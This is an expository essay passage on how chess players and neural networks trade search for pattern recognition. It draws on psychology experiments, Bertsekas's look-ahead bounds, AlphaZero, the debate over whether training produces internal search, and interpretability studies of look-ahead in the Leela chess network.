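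Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games by the same grandmasters at different speeds. They used a computer to count blunders, usually defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best available. In slow games, with about three minutes per move, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves. In rapid games, with less than half a minute per move, they made 6.85. When they played blindfold at about the rapid speed, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid rate. Chabris and Hearst concluded that recognition theorists had underestimated the importance of search.

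Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in his reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003). The players had lost five sixths of their thinking time, but their blunders had risen by only 36.5%. He argued that if search were the key to their strength, a cut of that size should have hurt their play much more. He also pointed out that recognition theories predict some decline, because a player with less time also recognizes fewer patterns. Neither side had said in advance how large a decline its theory required, so the figures could not be used to choose between the theories.

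Gobet also objected that top players lose more games through small errors than through gross ones, and a count of blunders misses the small ones. Vidulich and Tsang therefore add up every shortfall from the computer's preferred move. They compared 20 grandmasters in slow games and in blitz games against the same opponents. The average loss per move was 0.20 pawns in slow games and 0.38 in blitz, and it was greater in blitz for 18 of the 20 players. Vidulich and Tsang take this as evidence against recognition as the primary basis of expertise. It does show that even the best players in the world need time to play their best. But Gobet's reply applies here too, since blitz left them about 7.5 seconds per move instead of three minutes, and a grandmaster who loses 0.38 pawns per move is still playing very good chess.

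Time limits may also be a poorer way to separate search from fast processes than both sides assume. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that blitz greatly reduces search, so if blitz results track overall skill, fast processes must account for most of the differences in skill. Players' ranks in blitz tournaments did account for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rating ranks. But the masters in Campitelli's study examined positions about four times as fast as the class B player, and someone who searches that fast will also win at blitz, partly by searching. Vidulich and Tsang also describe work by Chang and Lane in which blitz players, especially the stronger ones, spent their time unevenly, stopping to think for a considerable time on selected moves.

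### What experts gain from a few more minutes

Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes for a tactical position and had them think aloud. They then compared the first move each player mentioned with the move the player finally chose, which avoided comparing different games. Vidulich and Tsang report that the final moves were better for both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker one (1836), and that the gain was largest in difficult positions.

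On easy positions, the stronger players stayed with their first idea 73% of the time and the weaker players 50%. On difficult positions, the figures were 22% and 25%. So the stronger players relied on recognition more than the weaker players did only where it worked well.

However, the first move a player mentions is not purely intuitive. *Intuition in chess*, a later study of world-class players, notes that people name a move only after getting their bearings, which took two to three minutes on average in de Groot and Gobet's recordings. They may already have done a good deal of thinking by then, in which case the comparison understates what thinking adds.

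### Thinking longer where it pays

If experts search when they need to and not otherwise, their thinking time should follow the difficulty of the position. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on about 12.5 million games from Lichess. For each position they asked the Stockfish engine for its preferred move after looking one ply ahead and again after a search to depth 15. They defined the benefit of thinking as

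Δ*U* = *U*(deep move) − *U*(shallow move)

where *U* is the chance of winning after the move, as judged by the deeper search. In one of their positions, a one-ply search has Black's queen take a pawn. A deeper search finds that this lets White start a mating attack with a rook sacrifice, and that Black should offer to trade queens instead. The benefit of thinking there is large. Where both searches prefer the same move, it is zero.

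Players took longer over a move when the benefit of thinking was greater. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not raise it at all. This link was stronger for higher-rated players at every time setting, though the paper describes the change with rating as modest. The result held when a program trained to imitate weaker players replaced Stockfish's shallow choice. This replacement checked whether the result arose simply because the shallow choice resembles a strong player's first instinct more than a weak player's.

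A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it. Russek and colleagues found that people also slowed down when the values of the leading moves were uncertain, even in positions where a deeper search would have confirmed the obvious choice.

Players who use their time more selectively can also use less of it. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, picked two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In both, stronger players moved sooner than weaker ones and chose better moves. In the position where thinking longer helped, weaker players improved a great deal with a slower clock, while stronger players improved less because they already chose well at the fastest setting. The stronger players may have searched less in these two positions, but move times alone can't show that,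 because if experts examine several times as many positions per minute, they can search more in less time.

### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Recognition can also mislead people. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. Over 80% kept using that method on later puzzles that had a much shorter solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

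Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in strong chess players. They gave the players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. Both begin with the same queen check. One is a five-move smothered mate, a famous sequence in which the player sacrifices the queen and then mates the trapped king with a knight. The other is less familiar and takes three moves. In a second version of the position, the researchers moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate and left the shorter one. The table gives the share of players who found the three-move mate.

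| | Both mates possible | Only the shorter mate possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | – |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
| Class C | – | 0% |

Every expert who saw the second version solved it, so those who had failed on the first did not lack the ability. With the familiar mate on the board, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the drop in performance at roughly three standard deviations of skill, or 600 Elo points. The estimate is rough because each group had between six and eleven players, and the lowest comparison, between candidate masters and class C players, is between two solution rates of 0%.

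The players who failed all saw the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter solution. They searched for a median of eight or nine seconds before giving up, while the grandmasters found it after a median of seven. Leela's middle layers favored the winning move before later layers overrode it, whereas the players who failed seem never to have thought of the shorter solution.

Grandmasters were the only group in which everyone escaped the pull of the familiar smothered mate, even though they have seen more smothered mates than anyone. If expertise made players more rigid, the strongest players should have been the most affected. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that grandmasters had both patterns in memory and had stored the rarer one well enough to recall it within a few seconds. If so, they did better because they recognized more during a search that was no longer than anyone else's.

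## Why learning might replace search, and why it might not

Human players sometimes use better recognition to skip search and sometimes to extend it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, shows exactly when judgment can replace search altogether.

The account starts from the value of a state, which is the total reward a player can still collect from there with the best possible play. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. If *V*\*(*s*) is the true value of state *s*, *r* is the reward for a move and *s*′ is the state the move leads to, then

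*V*\*(*s*) = max over moves of [*r* + *γV*\*(*s*′)]

This is Bellman's equation. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022) states that a way of playing is optimal if and only if it always picks a move that attains the best value in this equation, though it uses costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize. A player who knew *V*\* exactly could check the position each legal move leads to and choose the move with the highest resulting value. In the earlier knight sacrifice, the position after knight to g6 would already have the value of a win, so the player would not need to foresee the pawn's capture or the rook's reply.

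This is realistic in a small enough game. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, as Hubinger and colleagues note. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to compute *V*\*, so human and artificial players have to work with estimates.

### What an inaccurate estimate costs

Suppose a player's estimates of value are wrong by at most *e*, and future value is discounted by a factor *γ* per step. If the player looks one step ahead, the estimate for one move may be too high by *γe* and the estimate for another too low by *γe*, so the player may choose a move up to 2*γe* worse than the best one. The same loss can occur at every later step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2*γe*/(1 − *γ*).

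Now let the player look *ℓ* steps ahead, make the first move of the best line, and then plan again from the new position. The rewards along each line are known, and the estimates matter only at the end of it, where discounting has already shrunk their errors to *γ*^*ℓ* *e*. The total loss is then at most

2*γ*^*ℓ* *e* / (1 − *γ*)

Bertsekas gives this bound. Its one-step version goes back to a result he published in 1987, which Singh and Yee later tightened slightly.

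In the formula, a player can get stronger through better judgment, which lowers *e*, or deeper search, which raises *ℓ*. With *γ* = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and one step of look-ahead, the loss is at most 1.8. Cutting the error to 0.01 lowers that bound to 0.18. If the error stays at 0.1, the player has to look about 23 steps ahead to get the same bound. With *γ* = 0.99, where the distant future matters more, a tenfold cut in error lowers the bound as much as about 229 extra steps of look-ahead.

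The bound is weaker evidence than it seems that experts can stop searching, because it describes the worst case, in which the errors always fall where they do the most harm. Bertsekas calls it overly conservative. When the number of states is finite and *γ* is below 1, one-step look-ahead is already perfect once the error is small enough, because a player only needs to rank the best move first, not know its exact value. In such problems, a long enough look-ahead also gives perfect play however bad the estimates are (Bertsekas, 2024, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*).

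The bound also does not help with chess, where a win counts the same whether it takes twenty moves or sixty. This corresponds to *γ* = 1, which makes the bound infinite. Singh and Yee also point out that their result does not address how a learner arrives at good estimates. A tenfold gain in accuracy may take far more computation than 22 extra steps of search, or far less.

A small control problem of the kind Bertsekas uses illustrates the trade-off. A cart stands at distance *x* from its target. At each step, a controller pushes it by some amount *u* and incurs a penalty of *x*² + *u*², which grows with both the distance and the size of the push. There is no discounting, and the best possible controller incurs a total penalty of 1.618*x*². Other controllers have only an estimate of future penalties, and plan one or more steps ahead before each push. Applying Bertsekas's formulas to this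 problem gives the following results.

| Estimated future cost | Steps planned | Actual total cost | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited | – |
| 0 | 2 | 1.667*x*² | 3% |
| 0 | 3 | 1.619*x*² | 0.06% |
| 3*x*² (85% too high) | 1 | 1.667*x*² | 3% |
| 2*x*² (24% too high) | 1 | 1.625*x*² | 0.4% |
| 2*x*² (24% too high) | 2 | 1.618*x*² | 0.01% |

If a controller plans one step ahead and estimates no penalty after that, it never pushes the cart, so the cart stays where it is and the total penalty grows forever. Planning a second step brings the controller's performance within 3% of the best. A controller with a poor estimate of the future penalty gets the same result by planning only one step. With a fairly good estimate, a second step makes little difference.

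Bertsekas explains these results by showing that one step of planning works like one round of Newton's method, a technique for solving equations that roughly squares a small error at each round. Search therefore corrects most of a moderate error very quickly and has little left to correct when the estimate is good. Small differences matter much more in chess, where moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. Leela's network was already at master level, and adding search still raised its rating by more than 500 points.

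### Recognition also makes search cheaper

So far, search and judgment have been substitutes. But a player can also use judgment to decide what to search.

Suppose every chess position has 30 legal moves. Following all of them for four plies produces 30⁴ = 810,000 lines. If a player can recognize three plausible moves in each position and ignore the rest, four plies produce 3⁴ = 81 lines. This cuts the work by a factor of 10,000, and the player still looks four plies ahead along the plausible moves.

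Whether total search falls then depends on whether the player uses the shorter candidate list to search deeper. A player who keeps to the original depth searches far less than before. A player who still examines 810,000 lines, but with three candidates per position, reaches about twelve plies, three times as deep. Counting candidate moves would show the same fall, from 30 to 3, in both cases. Gobet's masters behaved more like the second player, since they considered about half as many candidates as class A players but examined about as many positions.

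Searching only the moves that recognition suggests saves computation, but it can miss the best line of play. If the three candidates include the best move 95% of the time, and misses are independent, the best line survives a four-ply search 81% of the time and a twelve-ply search only 54% of the time. A quick filter is most likely to throw out sacrifices like knight to g6. A system that relies on recognition to search deeper therefore needs either very good recognition or occasional checks of moves that look bad.

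### Training a network on the results of search

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go, joins the two in a loop. Its network takes a position and gives an estimate of its value together with a probability for each move. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. AlphaZero plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which gives most of its attention to moves the network rates highly and uses the network's value estimates at the ends of lines.
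2. The search produces a better choice of move than the network made alone, because it has examined some of the consequences.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices the search made, and its value estimates closer to the results of the games.
4. The next round of games uses the improved network to guide the search.

The third step amortizes the search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, is one of the clearer accounts of this idea. It contrasts direct optimization, which works out an answer from scratch for each situation, with amortized optimization, which learns a mapping from situations to answers.

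Amortization saves computation only if the system uses the result often enough. The 15.3 billion Stockfish scores in the study by Ruoss and colleagues correspond to roughly half a billion positions, at 30 legal moves each. Even ignoring the computation used for training, the network must choose moves in more positions than that before the approach saves any. A popular chess program can easily reach that number, but amortization can't save computation on a problem that comes up only once.

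With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best answer, but an amortized one would only produce the best possible summary of its training examples. A network that perfectly imitated a 400-simulation search would repeat that search's mistakes. AlphaZero avoids this limit because the search its network learns from improves as the network does.

The same loop explains why search can keep adding strength even after a network has learned from it. If a network's instant judgment is as good as a four-ply search, a four-ply search that applies this judgment at the end of each line roughly matches an eight-ply search. If training then passes all of that on to the next network, a four-ply search with the new network roughly matches a twelve-ply search. Real networks learn only part of this, so search can add even more. Bertsekas writes that AlphaZero plays much better with search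 than with its network alone, because search corrects errors that training inevitably leaves. He also credits the success of modern chess programs mainly to long look-ahead and less to the trained network, but he gives no measurements of either contribution.

*Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) analyzes a family of learning algorithms mathematically and finds that deeper look-ahead search during training lets them approach the best policy in fewer rounds and with fewer samples, though each round takes more computation.

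Search can also be less useful in a game that branches quickly. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, looked only one or two steps ahead because every roll of the dice multiplies the possibilities. Its 1996 version added rollouts, in which the program plays many games from the current position, either to the end or part of the way, and averages the results. According to Bertsekas, this version played much better than the program without rollouts, so simulation improved on the trained evaluation even though searching a wide tree of moves was impractical.

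All of this concerns search that programmers attach to a network. Whether training also leads a network to search internally is a separate question.

### Why training might produce an internal search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favor internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining options in half. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total, and the system will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on heuristics, but it then has to divide them among all *N* situations. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the system faces. The best choice of *x* is the one that maximizes

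(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Some invented numbers show how the balance shifts. Let *P* be 10,000 and let a search of *x* bits cost *x*² bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits from heuristics, per situation | Bits from search, per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

When a system faces only ten kinds of situation, training can prepare it for each one and search is hardly worth building, but when there are two hundred, it is best to devote all resources to search.

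Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that situations have nothing in common. A rule like "don't leave the queen where a pawn can take it" helps in millions of chess positions, so a network can prepare for most of them without treating each separately. They also mention in a footnote that *x* has a ceiling, because a trained system has limited computing power when it runs. In the example with two hundred kinds of situation, a network with room for only 20 bits of search would get 48 bits per situation from heuristics and 20 from search, so it would again rely mostly on heuristics even though the task is the same.

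Their other main argument is about compression. A program that finds its way through any maze can be shorter than a complete list of turns through one long maze. If training is biased toward policies with short descriptions, it may produce the path-finding program even when the system only sees one maze.

The paper is less one-sided than later summaries of it. Hubinger and colleagues write that for many machine learning models, which take far more computation to train than to run once, it seems generally better to do the work during training and produce a network of heuristics. They expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics too. They also doubt that training can easily reach a search algorithm, because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in small steps that each improve its performance a little, and much of a search algorithm may have to be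 in place before it improves anything. That obstacle may be smaller than it sounds, since a game-playing network could start by representing the opponent's most likely reply, which would already help, and then represent later moves.

In 2019 they singled out chess and Go as games where heuristics alone did not seem to be enough. They thought that a plain network that learned to play chess well without an attached search would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally. Networks have since reached grandmaster level in fast games without an attached search, so the claim can now be tested. The look-ahead in Leela's network is some evidence for a weaker version of it.

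### Why training might not

Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the compression argument wrongly attributes a habit of human programmers to gradient descent. Programmers' time costs more than computers' time, so programmers look for short programs, which tend to use search. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is about the shortest possible sorting program, but it is extremely slow.

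Gradient descent works under a different constraint, a fixed limit on computation and memory. Vendrov describes a typical network as having perhaps 50 steps that must run one after another, 100 million multiplications in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training favors whatever gives the best answers within those limits, so it would produce search only if search improved the answers more than heuristics using the same computation. Vendrov expects that search usually won't, and that networks will end up closer to a "diffuse bundle of heuristics".

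The argument allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes have few regularities to learn, so heuristics are not an easier alternative and a network may well learn to search. Vendrov also grants that evolution may have favored search in people, because a genome is much too small to specify a brain's wiring directly and has to compress it. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point about evolution, and both accept that gradient descent doesn't have this limit, because it sets each weight directly.

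Conjecture's post adds that the structure of networks makes a powerful internal search hard to build. Search usually repeats the same operation many times and branches as it goes, while an ordinary forward pass has a fixed length and no loops. This does not rule out a small search, because a network can process several candidate moves in parallel within a layer and needs extra layers only to search deeper.

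*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) is a recent version of the same view. It describes large language models as huge collections of short computations that can feed into one another, with nearly all the optimization happening in training. The evidence is partly that models that fail at a problem tend to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of earlier failures to build a complicated new plan. This observation is informal, and weak search would explain it about as well as no search. Readers also objected that a language model can draw on internal results from earlier words, so its computations are less isolated than the post suggests. The post acknowledges that long written reasoning complicates the account, because it adds many more steps in sequence.

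### What the two sides concede

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, a reply to Vendrov, Wentworth (2022) argues that people who dismiss internal search imagine an inefficient version of it, in which a system invents complete plans and throws most of them away.

His counterexample is someone planning a trip to the grocery store. Free time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so the planner first looks for a gap in the calendar. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so the gap should come at the end of the day. The planner chooses the store last, picking whichever one is nearby. Each step rules out many plans at once, so the planner doesn't imagine a hundred trips and compare them.

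Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process needs heuristics to be fast. This seems to favor specialized systems, since a heuristic for mazes doesn't help plan a grocery trip, but there are general ways to produce heuristics. One is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. For a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps decide which passage to try first. For the grocery trip, the same method gives the heuristic "find a free hour first."

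He also argues that good searches call themselves to solve subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner might look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search that accepts any goal can handle both, which is a reason to expect training to produce one general search rather than many specialized ones. Someone might later be able to redirect that general search.

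Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument, wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting efficient internal search, and added it to his list of caveats. But he thought the argument from self-calling searches applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has separate weights in each layer, so a search that calls itself needs a separate copy for every level.

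Wentworth and Vendrov disagreed about compression. Wentworth argued that a policy that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov answered that training favors small weights, which is different from favoring short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were really free, it should have been possible to shrink GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Another participant replied that a policy would already be much easier to find if half of a network's directions of variation were free, and that free directions need not line up with individual, removable parameters. The exchange ended without a test that both sides would accept.

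Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities is "not very search-like". Wentworth would call the same person a good searcher. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, the grocery planner does search, but over partial plans such as "some time after work". A network that planned this way might never represent two complete plans at once, so a researcher who looked inside it for competing sequences of moves could find none and wrongly conclude that it does not search.

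Wentworth and Vendrov also nearly agree on where search should appear. Both expect more of it where situations vary and shortcuts are scarce, and Vendrov also expects more in networks that can loop. The Sokoban network fits this description well, since it is recurrent and the levels it plays differ greatly. A language model finishing a common phrase is at the opposite extreme.

### A forward pass saves nothing by stopping early

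People have reasons to stop searching once they recognize the answer, and learned systems may not share them. Thinking is tiring, and a chess player who saves two minutes on an easy move can use them on a hard one. Neither side's argument depends on this gap in the analogy with human experts, but it matters for the claim about chess masters.

A forward pass does not get shorter when the problem is easy. *LLMs and computation complexity* illustrates this with two sentences for a language model to complete. One ends in "the United States of", so the next word is trivial. Completing the other requires the result of applying a scrambling function to a short text 500 times, which takes a long calculation. The model performs the same amount of computation for the next word in each case. Even if a network's early layers already favor the right move, its remaining layers still run.

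This removes the most obvious reason for a network to stop searching as it improves. Suppose a network has learned to look ahead, and later acquires heuristics that give the right move in 99% of positions. A person with those heuristics would mostly stop looking ahead. But training creates no pressure to remove the network's look-ahead just because it is usually unnecessary, as long as it still helps in the remaining 1%.

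Look-ahead still has to compete for a network's limited layers and capacity. If each ply of look-ahead took two layers, for example, a 15-layer network could follow a line for at most seven plies, and only if nothing else had to happen in sequence. The weights and activations used for look-ahead are also unavailable for recognizing patterns. As heuristics improve, look-ahead makes a difference in fewer positions, and at some point the network may perform better if training puts that capacity to another use. Many training methods also shrink weights that contribute little. So search could still fade from a network as it learns, displaced by something more useful. This should happen sooner in a small network than in a large one.

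Training can also replace stored answers with calculation, the reverse of how human expertise is usually described. Vendrov mentions a network that first memorized its training examples and then, under steady pressure towards small weights, slowly replaced the memorized answers with a general method.

Finally, chess players have to improve by making better use of the same brain. Developers can train a network for longer, which resembles practice, but they can also build a larger one, with more layers for following a line of moves and more capacity for storing patterns. Longer training might reduce search in a network of fixed size because its layers and capacity are limited. Making the network larger eases those limits, so a larger and stronger network could contain more search than a smaller one, even if search declined in each network during training.

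## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone whether a trained network will contain look-ahead, so they have examined real networks. They know most about Leela's policy network, which they study without its usual external search.

### Strong play with no search attached

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a grandmaster-level network, an early demonstration that a network can play chess very well without external search. The network scores one move at a time, so a program runs it once for each legal move and plays the move with the best score. They also trained smaller networks the same way. In their tournament, the versions with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters scored 2025, 2259 and 2299, so the last doubling in size added only 40 points.

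Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger successor with 191 million parameters in *Chessformer*. They trained it on games that Leela played against itself using search, and changed the design so that the network can link squares according to how pieces move. In a tournament that fixed the 270-million-parameter network's rating at 2299, the new network was rated 2374 with a single forward pass per move, using less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation. When a program used it to evaluate the position after every legal move, its rating was 2466.

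Ratings cannot show whether these networks look ahead internally. That takes tests of their activations.

### From the rook's square back to the knight's

Jenner and colleagues began with a guess about where Leela would store a future move. Its output stage computes the score of each move from the activations at two squares, the one where the piece starts and the one where it lands. They expected information about later moves to be on those moves' squares too. In the knight sacrifice described at the start, the first move lands on g6, Black's capture also lands on g6, and the third move, the rook's, lands on h4. (They count each side's move separately, so "third move" means the third ply.)

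They tested the guess on about 22,500 puzzles, each with a winning line of at least three plies. They measured effects in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that Leela gives to the correct first move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size would lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

For comparison, the researchers took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the landing squares of the first and third moves and the square where they had altered the board. Among the 61 remaining squares, this largest effect averaged only 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

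The square that matters most is the altered square in the early layers, the third move's landing square in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square in the last layers. One would expect this if information about the rook on h4 had to reach g6 before the network could choose the knight move. The landing square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect, even in puzzles where neither of the other moves landed there. One explanation Jenner and colleagues offer is that suppressing Black's best reply doesn't make White's first move worse.

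Leela moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which determine how much information one square takes from another. Of the network's 360 heads, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, or from h4 to g6 in the example. Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

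Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The team found 78 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. A "rook head", for example, links a square to the squares a rook could reach from it. They then blocked the heads that matched the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. In the example, this would cut the link between a rook on h4 and the king it attacks. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose lines continue past the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

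After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92% of the time. The task was favorable because every puzzle had one clearly best line, Leela had solved all of them, and the researchers gave the probe the first move's landing square. The figure does not mean that Leela has already chosen its next move in 92% of ordinary positions.

The h4 square would also be important if Leela had merely stored a pattern in which a knight sacrifice goes with a rook ready to swing across. But the same rook heads are active wherever the rook is going to land, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. A stored pattern that included the later rook move would still count as look-ahead. It is harder to tell whether the network computes the line afresh or recalls it.

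### Further ahead, and along two lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies. These are the player's third and fourth moves, counting the present one as the first, so "seven moves ahead" means the player's own fourth move. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh ply is weaker. Probes found its landing square with low accuracy, though more often than probes on a random network did, and Cruz suggests that it is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

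The size of the effect depended on which squares the moves used. It was strongest when the player moved a piece to a square, the opponent captured it there, and the player then moved to a different square. It was weakest when the player next recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The same pattern held whether the sequence began with the first move or the third, which suggests that Leela uses the same mechanism to look different distances ahead.

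That mechanism does not cover every case. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most in sacrifices, particularly those that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer seems to do similar work in some longer lines that don't end in mate. In three-ply puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. In those puzzles, Leela either spreads look-ahead over many heads or looks ahead less.

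Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. To look for a second, Cruz collected 609 positions in which Leela gave about half its probability to each of two first moves and the two lines used different squares. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so the later moves of both lines were affecting the choice.

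This comes close to search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. The network represents the continuations of two lines, each continuation supports its line's first move, and the output stage gives the move with more support a higher probability. But probabilities must sum to one, so weakening one line automatically raises the probability of the other line's first move. The experiment does not show that Leela compares the lines before the output stage, or that it rates the outcome of each. Cruz also chose positions where Leela's probabilities did not clearly favor one move, and the network may represent two lines less often where one move stands out. He concedes that his results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

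*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar picture of a larger Leela network, using a newer method. It breaks the network's computation into thousands of simple features, such as "an opposing rook covers this square". For each of the network's two preferred moves, the paper lists the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their features. The overlap was under 2% when the network clearly preferred one move and about 14% when both moves started from the same square.

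So the network evaluates its leading moves largely in parallel. Lin and colleagues note that this fits the output stage, which reads each move from its own pair of squares, so the separation may result as much from the network's design as from anything like weighing alternatives. Many of the features also describe the present position. In one case study, Lin and colleagues traced the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found, but they did not measure how common it is.

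### How the choice of puzzles affects the result

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept one in forty. They did most of the sorting with Little Demon 2, a network with 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela. They discarded a puzzle if:

- Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find;
- Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves;
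- Little Demon 2 gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply, which would mean that the reply was not obvious.

Little Demon 2 was also the weaker network that helped them choose the altered positions for patching.

This design is sensible for showing that look-ahead exists. A puzzle that a tiny network can solve probably does not require look-ahead, so including it would dilute the effect. Jenner and colleagues say they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. But they measured look-ahead only on puzzles where weaker pattern recognition fails, so their averages depend on Little Demon 2 as well as Leela.

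In an invented example, a strong network solves 900 puzzles. Patching the third move's square lowers the log odds by 0.2 in the 600 easy puzzles, 1.0 in the 200 medium ones and 2.5 in the 100 hard ones. The table shows the average a researcher would report after discarding the puzzles that a comparison network can solve.

| The comparison network solves | Puzzles left | Average fall in log odds |
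|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0.63 |
| The easy ones | 300 | 1.50 |
| The easy and medium ones | 100 | 2.50 |

The strong network is the same in every row, but it seems to rely on look-ahead four times as much in the last row as in the first. Chess psychologists had a similar problem, because masters searched far more on hard positions than on the ones de Groot used.

In the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 47% of puzzles, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece. The real filter raised this share to 83%. Jenner and colleagues found the strongest effects in these puzzles. In the remaining 17%, most of the effects were weaker, and the single weight in head 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

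The filter would cause more trouble in a comparison between networks. Suppose we use the same 900 puzzles and a comparison network that solves the easy ones. A weaker network solves the 200 medium puzzles but none of the 100 hard ones, and its average fall is 1.0. With more training it learns better patterns, which halves the fall on the medium puzzles to 0.5, but it now also solves the hard ones, where the fall is 2.5. Its average therefore rises to (200 × 0.5 + 100 × 2.5)/300, or about 1.17.

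The average has risen even though the network relies half as much on look-ahead in every puzzle that it could already solve. Look-ahead would therefore decline with competence in a study that tested only the medium puzzles, but grow in one that filtered the puzzles again at each stage. This is the expected result if networks develop as chess players seem to, using recognition for easy positions and search for hard ones, so researchers need to report which positions they held fixed.

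### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solves, which leaves out look-ahead that does not lead to the right move. To look for it, Sandmann and colleagues took the activations after each layer, skipped the remaining layers, and sent the result through Leela's normal output stage. This gave them a complete chess player for each layer, and they ran a tournament between these players. The table lists some of their Elo ratings. Layers are numbered from 0, so the full network ends with layer 14.

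| Read out after layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, then climbs steeply. The climb begins at about the layer where information about the third move reaches the first move's square, which fits the idea that look-ahead contributes much of the late gain. The timing is only suggestive, because other computations also finish in those layers. These ratings also cannot replace a comparison of weak and strong networks. Training fitted the output stage to the last layer's activations, so an earlier layer may contain more useful information than its rating suggests.

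Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles that a middle layer solves but the full network gets wrong "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with the 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate.

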